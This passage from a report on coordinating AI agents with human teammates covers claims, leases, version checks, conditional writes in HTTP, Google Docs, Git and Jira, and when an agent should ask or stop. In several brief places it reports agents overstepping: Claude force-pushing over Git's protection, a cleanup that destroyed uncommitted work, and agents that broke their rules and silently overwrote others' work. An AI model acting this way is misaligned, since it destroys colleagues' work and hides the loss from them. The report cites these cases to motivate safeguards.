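Zhang and colleagues also use continuous planning, in which one agent reviews the results so far and gives the others new assignments each round. The planning agent used less than 0.6% of the tokens. Without its assignments, the other agents repeatedly built the same feature. This is good evidence for assigning work centrally when the same software runs every agent, but nobody in the experiment could ignore the assignments and start something else.

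A team could combine the two approaches by scheduling its agents around whatever its people have claimed. If the colleague claimed the export bug at 9:00, the planner would give the agent a different ticket. If she changed her plans, the planner would reassign only the agents. This seems more realistic than asking everyone to follow one schedule, but the planner needs access to people's claims.

### Missing, abandoned and competing claims

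None of these experiments included a person who might forget to record a claim. Suppose colleagues have already started 10 of the next 100 tickets an agent considers, but have claimed only seven of them. An agent that always checks for claims would avoid duplicating those seven, but could still duplicate the other three. The check could even make those three duplicates more likely if the agent takes an empty assignee field as proof that a ticket is free. Software could create a claim when someone starts a branch, much as the older check-out systems did, but a trial would need to measure how often this claims work that nobody intends to continue.

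Abandoned claims are another gap in these tests. Carlini once saw an agent accidentally shut down the program running it. If that happened while the agent held a task, its claim file could remain until someone removed it. A lease, which makes a claim expire after a set time, would solve this, but no experiment here compares lease lengths in a team. A person may need a claim to last through a meeting or overnight, but a lease that long would let a crashed agent block a ticket all day. Whoever takes over an expired claim also has to find out whether the previous worker left anything usable.

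Many agents claiming at once will often choose the same task. If *N* agents each choose at random from *K* tasks, Cho and Lee's formula gives the chance of at least one clash:

```
1 − (1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × ... × (1 − (N − 1)/K)
```

If each agent picks a task at random, the chance that at least two pick the same one is 20% for two agents and five tasks, and about 72% for 16 agents and 100 tasks. The chance could be higher in practice, because Carlini's agents usually chose the next most obvious problem. A refused claim wastes little effort if the agent can quickly pick another task, but repeated attempts can add up. In one AgentRoom run with four agents, two claimed the same files within seconds, both gave them up, and one then claimed them again. The judge's average score also fell from 0.669 with two agents to 0.489 with four, although Cho and Lee didn't establish why.

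Claiming tasks may not keep agents apart when there is no other task to pick. When Carlini's agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively one large task, they all hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by using an established compiler for most of the kernel's files and the agents' compiler for the rest, so that the agents could work on different bugs in different files.

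## A sequence of checks for trackers, documents, chat and code

A claim prevents duplicate work only if the agent looks for it before starting, and a version check protects a document only when the agent saves it. An agent therefore needs different checks at different times, which the procedure below puts in order. Researchers have tested several parts of this procedure, but apparently not the whole sequence.

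```
BEFORE STARTING
  search tickets, chat, documents, branches, and open
  and recent pull requests for the same goal
  find the owner: whoever would have to redo or repair the work
  hold or freeze in force:         stop and tell the requester
  someone already doing it:        ask them, or take other work
  unrecorded work likely enough:   ask the likeliest person
  record a claim, then read all the claims again
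  someone else's came first:       withdraw

WHILE WORKING
  keep the version number of everything read
  something read has changed:      reread it, redo what relied on it
  work spreads to a new item:      check for claims, widen own claim

BEFORE EACH WRITE
  reread the target and whatever the write relies on
  compare the text first read, the current text and own text
  both changes can stand:          add own change to the current text
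  they contradict each other:      ask the owner
  write only if the version is still the one just compared
  write refused:                   reread and compare; after 3 refusals, ask

AFTER WRITING
  read the result back
  tell the people affected what changed
  release the claim, even if the work failed
```

The evidence is strongest for the checks near the moment of writing and weakest for those before the work begins.

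| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Search for the same goal | Mostly argument. Repository records show that duplicates happen, but no trial has counted how many a search prevents |
| Look for holds and freezes | Argument only |
| Claim before starting | A few small tests between agents, none with a person who forgets to claim |
| Watch for changes to what was read | Tests of CoAgent on tasks designed to conflict |
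| Reread after a change | Liu and colleagues' small experiment, in which the agents chose whether to reread |
| Write only if the version is unchanged | Tests, and the design itself, for preventing lost updates. Weaker evidence that the finished work is better |
| Ask | SyncMind, where the best model did somewhat better with a simulated collaborator to question |
| Confirm, report and release | Argument, including the duty to communicate in joint intentions theory |

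An agent should search for the goal as well as the ticket number, because two people can describe the same bug differently. One might write "failing exports" and the other "CSV download times out". The search should also include recently finished work, since a colleague may have merged a fix yesterday without closing the ticket.

A hold can be harder to find than a claim because it often covers work that it doesn't mention. If a manager writes "no changes to billing until Friday" in chat, the hold applies to every billing ticket but won't appear on any of them. The agent should search for words such as "hold" and "freeze" along with the name of the part of the product it will change. A team can make this search more reliable by keeping all its current freezes in one place.

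### The export ticket with the checks

If the agent can read the chat, its search at 10:00 finds the colleague's message, "taking the export bug". The agent then either asks her whether she wants help or takes another ticket, so the bug isn't fixed twice.

In the original example, the agent couldn't open the chat. It should tell the person who started it that it hasn't checked there: "The tracker shows nobody on this, but I can't see chat. Has anyone taken it?" That person can find the answer in seconds. If the agent reports only that "the ticket is free," the person won't know that it didn't check chat.

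Now suppose that the colleague told nobody. Her branch is on her laptop, and she wrote nothing in the chat or on the ticket. However widely the agent searches, it finds no sign of her work. It can still find out who is likely to know. The repository's history shows that she changed the export code last week, so the agent sends her a message:

> The export ticket looks free. Have you started on it? I'm writing a test that reproduces the failure in the meantime.

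If she replies that she is halfway through a fix, the agent gives her the test and stops. If she doesn't reply, the agent claims the ticket, finishes the test and opens its fix as a draft. They may still both write a fix, but less work is wasted because the test is useful whichever fix the team keeps.

Suppose she is happy for the agent to add its paragraph to the design document. At 10:30 the agent rereads the document and compares three texts:

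```
read at 10:00:    Exports stop after 30 seconds.
current text:     Exports stop after 120 seconds.
agent's copy:     Exports stop after 30 seconds.  [new paragraph]
```

The agent never meant to change the limit, so it keeps the colleague's 120 and adds only its own paragraph to the current text. It also has to check whether it would have written the same paragraph if it had read "120" at the start. If the paragraph tells customers to try again after 30 seconds, the agent has to rewrite it, even though nobody else has edited it. The agent then saves only if the document is still at the version it has just compared.

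### Conditional requests on the web

Many of the tools agents use send their changes over HTTP, the protocol of the web, which has had a version check for many years. The 2014 specification edited by Fielding says that a client can attach conditions to requests that change or delete something, to prevent the "lost update" problem. A server labels each version of an item with a tag, and the client sends the tag back when it saves:

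```
agent reads the item                 server returns tag "v7"
agent saves with If-Match: "v7"      still v7: accepted
                                     changed:  412 Precondition Failed
```

After a refusal, the agent has to fetch the item again, apply its change to the new text and send the result with the new tag. Repeating the old request will fail every time, according to the reference site http.dev. The site also describes a condition, `If-None-Match: *`, that lets a client create an item only if it doesn't exist yet. This would suit claims, because if two agents tried to create a claim with the same name, the server would accept only one.

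Sending a condition doesn't guarantee that the server checks it. In a discussion among people who work on the standard, Thomson (2025) quotes the current rule that a server must evaluate the condition before acting, but Strauss explains that a server may ignore the condition for an item it doesn't tag. Before relying on the check, whoever sets up the agent should try writing to a test item with a wrong tag and see whether the server refuses the write.

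A tag may also belong to only one form of an item, such as its web page, when the agent writes to another. A draft published through the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, proposes a condition that would work across forms, but the draft is not a standard.

### Google Docs

Google tells developers whose software edits documents to "expect the document state to change" between calls. Developers have to handle these changes themselves, although people typing in the browser don't have to think about them. One danger is that edits refer to numbered positions in the text, which can go out of date. When the colleague changed "30" to "120", everything after it moved by one character. An agent using the positions from 10:00 could insert its paragraph one character too early, in the middle of a word.

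The developer can choose what happens if someone has edited the document since the agent read it:

- **Require a revision.** The agent sends the revision it read as `requiredRevisionId`. If that is no longer the latest, Google processes nothing and returns an error, according to Google's *Class WriteControl*.
- **Target a revision.** The agent sends it as `targetRevisionId`, and Google merges the agent's edits with everyone else's.
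- **Send neither.** Google applies the edits to the latest revision, whatever it contains.

Targeting a revision works well for a small independent edit, such as adding a paragraph. Requiring a revision is safer when the edit relies on other text, because merging doesn't check whether the new paragraph still makes sense beside, for example, a new limit. A target revision usually works for only several minutes after the agent reads it, as Google notes, and for less time in a busy document. The agent that read the design document at 10:00 would probably have to read it again at 10:30 with either method.

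All the edits in one request take effect together or not at all, so a colleague never sees half of them. The response shows separately whether any comments were saved. An agent that explains its edit in a comment should check that the comment was saved. Otherwise, it may leave the edit unexplained.

### GitHub and Git

GitHub requires the version check for updating or deleting a single file through its API. The request must include the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents. If the file has changed since the agent read it, the hash no longer matches and GitHub returns a conflict error. The check does not detect changes to other files the agent relied on.

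A tool can also defeat this check by accident. Suppose the agent reads a file at 10:00, someone else changes it, and at 10:30 the agent's tool fetches the current hash just to complete the write request. The hash matches, but it belongs to a version the agent has never seen. The tool should keep the hash from the read that the agent based its edit on.

For whole branches, Git normally rejects a push that would discard commits on the shared copy. Claude overrode this protection with `--force` in the near miss described by Karakun. Git offers a safer option, `--force-with-lease`, which replaces the branch only if it is still at the expected commit. In its short form, Git takes the expected commit from the local record of the shared branch, which a code editor may update in the background:

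```
agent bases its work on:                     commit a1
colleague pushes:                            commit b2
editor fetches, so the local record says:    b2

git push --force-with-lease                  allowed, b2 is lost
git push --force-with-lease=export-fix:a1    refused
```

The longer form names the commit that the agent saw. Another option, `--force-if-includes`, makes the short form safer by checking that the agent has incorporated the changes from the background fetch. It has no effect with the longer form.

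Leaving the expected commit empty tells Git that the branch must not exist yet, so a team could use this to record claims:

```
git push --force-with-lease=claim/export-bug: origin HEAD:claim/export-bug
```

Each party should push its own commit containing its name. If two agents pushed the same commit, the second would get a message that the branch was already up to date, which looks like success.

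### Ticket trackers and chat

In Azure DevOps, an update can begin by testing the ticket's revision number. Microsoft's example tests for revision 3 before changing the ticket's priority. An agent could include the same kind of test when assigning a ticket to itself, so that the assignment fails if anyone has changed the ticket since the agent read it.

Jira has no such check for ordinary edits. Users have asked for one and proposed a simple version, estimated at about two weeks' work, that warns whoever saves second. A product manager at Atlassian, which makes Jira, replied that there were no plans to build it, and the request is still marked unresolved. Atlassian also lists a request to let programs opt into optimistic locking as closed.

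A program usually changes a Jira ticket by reading it, altering some values and sending them back. Atlassian's *Updating an Issue via the JIRA REST APIs* says that the program need not send every field, so an agent that sends only the priority can't overwrite a colleague's new description. This doesn't help if both are editing the description. Atlassian's unresolved bug report *Parallel requests to update a system field can lead to values being lost* says that even updates that should only add values can fail in the version of Jira that companies run on their own servers.

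If two agents try to change a Jira ticket's status at the same instant, for example to "in progress", Jira lets only one succeed. This protects only against overlapping requests, so an agent can still change a ticket based on a status it read half an hour ago.

Reading the ticket back after claiming it doesn't solve the problem either. Agent A can assign itself the ticket, confirm that its name is there and start work. A second later agent B, which saw the field empty earlier, can do the same, leaving both agents working on the same ticket.

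A comment is a better way to claim a task because later comments don't replace it. Each party posts "I'm taking this", rereads all the comments, and withdraws if someone else claimed the task first. This works only if the tracker keeps comments in one order and shows each new comment to every later reader. The two AgentRoom agents that posted claims at the same moment might have avoided their clash this way, although nobody has tested the method in a tracker.

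The same method works in chat. A new message doesn't replace anything there either, but the agent's view of the conversation can go out of date. Slack, like most chat software, posts a message even if someone has answered the question since the sender last looked. The agent can reread the thread just before posting, but someone could still reply in the short time between the two steps.

None of these checks works across products. An agent can't tell GitHub to open a pull request only if the Jira ticket is unchanged and nobody has mentioned exports in Slack. The agent has to reread the ticket and the chat immediately before opening the pull request, and accept the risk that one of them changes in between.

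### What agents' tools and instructions say

Agents usually reach these products through tools that someone else wrote, and the tool determines whether a version check happens. GitHub (2026) provides a server that lets agents read repositories and manage tickets and pull requests. A code change proposed by advancedresearcharray (2026) describes a weakness in the tool that uploads several files at once. The tool read the branch, built a commit and then updated the branch. If a colleague pushed in between, GitHub rejected the update, and the tool didn't handle that case.

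The proposed change makes the tool try again. A retry is safe if the colleague changed other files, but if she changed the same ones, it could overwrite her versions with the agent's old copies. A tool should retry automatically only when the files it is replacing haven't changed, and otherwise return the differences to the agent.

Claude Code's note that files have changed on disk gives the agent a reason to reread them, but the model still decides whether to do so. Written instructions also depend on the model choosing to follow them. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* publishes its rules for engineer agents, which must edit only their assigned functions and, before changing a file, check whether another engineer has already changed it. If someone else's code makes a test fail, the engineer must report the problem to the manager instead of fixing it. In the comparison that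 relied on instructions alone, agents often broke the rules and silently overwrote each other's work.

Agents still need instructions, because a version check can't determine whether a colleague's edit is right. But software should enforce whatever it can check automatically. *Claim Plane*, for example, separates permission to add to a file from permission to replace, delete or rename it. An agent that only has permission to add can't erase a colleague's paragraph, even if it is wrong about what the document contains.

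### When to proceed, propose, ask or stop

The agent's choice depends on whether a mistake would be easy to undo and whose work it would affect.

| | The agent's own work, or the owner has agreed | Someone else's work, or the owner is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, and a mistake would be noticed | Proceed | Propose a draft |
| Hard to undo, or a mistake could go unnoticed | Ask, showing exactly what will change | Stop until the owner agrees |

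An edit can still be hard to undo in a document with version history. The colleague could restore her 120-second limit in a minute, but only if she noticed it was gone. An edit also becomes harder to reverse as people build on it. Sharing can be irreversible even when deleting is possible. Team Agent could have removed its link to the unfinished poster, but anyone who had opened it would already have seen the poster.

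Google Docs has a mode that turns every edit in a request into a suggestion, which the owner can accept or reject. The agent can also require a specific revision of the document, so that it doesn't suggest changes to text that no longer exists. The equivalent for code is a draft pull request. Both protect the existing work, but someone still has to read them, so leaving 40 suggestions in a colleague's document is inconsiderate.

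If the agent asks about a reversible step and gets no answer, it can prepare a draft. If it wants to delete a branch that may hold somebody's unfinished work and nobody answers, it should stop and leave the branch in place. A request to "clean up" covers only what the person knew they were agreeing to. The developer who lost work in 29 worktrees had asked for a cleanup, but had not agreed to lose uncommitted changes.

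Very small additions don't need a draft. An agent can usually comment on a colleague's ticket to report a failed test, because the comment replaces nothing and the colleague can ignore it.

### When a question is worth asking

For duplicate work, the agent can estimate whether a question is likely to save time. Let *q* be the chance that someone has already started on a ticket that looks free, *H* the cost of a duplicate, *A* the cost of asking, and *r* the chance that asking reveals existing work. The expected costs are:

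```
start without asking:    q × H
ask first:               A + q × (1 − r) × H
```

Asking is cheaper when:

```
q > A / (r × H)
```

Suppose, for illustration, that duplicating work wastes 120 minutes, asking a colleague takes 5 minutes, and asking reveals existing work 80% of the time. The agent should then ask when *q*, the probability that someone has already started the work, is above 5 ÷ 96, or about 5.2%. Suppose also that colleagues have already started 10 of the next 100 tickets, and that searching the tracker alone would reveal two of those, while searching both the tracker and chat would reveal seven.

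| Where the agent searches | Chance that a ticket that looks free isn't | Cost of starting | Cost of asking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 10 in 100 (10%) | 12.0 minutes | 7.4 minutes |
| Tracker | 8 in 98 (8.2%) | 9.8 minutes | 7.0 minutes |
| Tracker and chat | 3 in 93 (3.2%) | 3.9 minutes | 5.8 minutes |

An agent that can't read chat should ask colleagues about every ticket that looks free before starting it. Access to chat lets the agent start without asking, so a wider search saves colleagues from questions as well as preventing duplicate work.

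The result depends heavily on whose time counts. If a duplicate wastes an hour of the agent's time but only ten minutes of a person's, a team might set *H* at 10. Asking would then be worthwhile only if *q* was above 62.5%. Otherwise, the team would do better to throw away an occasional duplicate. This reasoning doesn't apply to lost updates, because the colleague bears the loss.

### Slower work, more questions and private drafts

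Searching four systems before every task could easily take an agent half a minute. That is a long delay in a typical 45-second Claude Code turn, but a negligible one in a turn that runs for half an hour. An agent should therefore check more before larger tasks. It needs only a conditional write to correct a spelling mistake in a shared document, but it should do the full search before it takes a ticket and repeat parts of the search when the work expands.

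Coordination takes time on large jobs. STORM's Claude team needed about 13 hours for its 16 projects, while the worktree team needed about 8.6. Version checks don't explain all of the extra time, since the STORM team also passed nearly twice as many tests, but it would be wrong to promise that checks make work faster.

Questions can burden colleagues more than the agent's designer expects. A question that takes one person five minutes can take 12 minutes in total if 12 people in a channel each spend a minute on it. In the example above, that would raise the threshold for asking from 5.2% to 12.5%, so the agent should message the person most likely to know rather than the whole team. The wording matters too. Participants in Qadri and colleagues' study described Team Agent interrupting useful debates to suggest a meeting, which left people awkwardly having to turn each other down. A good question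 is specific and needs no answer if the agent's assumption is right. Teams could also restrict Team Agent's private messages to people who had agreed to receive them.

A team can use the answers to decide when the agent should stop asking. If 50 questions about tickets that look free reveal that a colleague had already started in one case, *q* is probably around 2%, and the agent can stop asking about similar tickets. This fits a view Qadri and colleagues found among participants, that an agent should earn its independence gradually.

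Wide searches also raise a privacy problem, even if the agent is polite. The agent needs to know that work exists, but its author may not want anyone to read it yet. One participant worried that what the agent learned in a space with 20 people would reach one with 1,500. Another wanted an agent that followed the discussions in a channel for team leads and was discreet about what it repeated elsewhere. People also find this hard, and one participant said even engineers sometimes couldn't tell which information to share widely.

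For most of the checks before starting, the agent only needs to know that somebody is working on exports and whom to ask. A team could let it see titles, owners and last-edit times in private folders, but not the text. Even a title can reveal too much, so for sensitive work the software could show only whether anyone is working on the task. Similarly, if the leads have privately decided to drop the export feature, they can mark the ticket "on hold until Friday, ask Maria" without giving the reason.

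The agent needs to read a draft only when what it plans to write would change the draft or rely on it. If it doesn't have access, it should ask the owner privately. If it has access only because a folder's sharing settings are too broad, it can contact the author about what it finds, but shouldn't quote or link to the draft in front of others.
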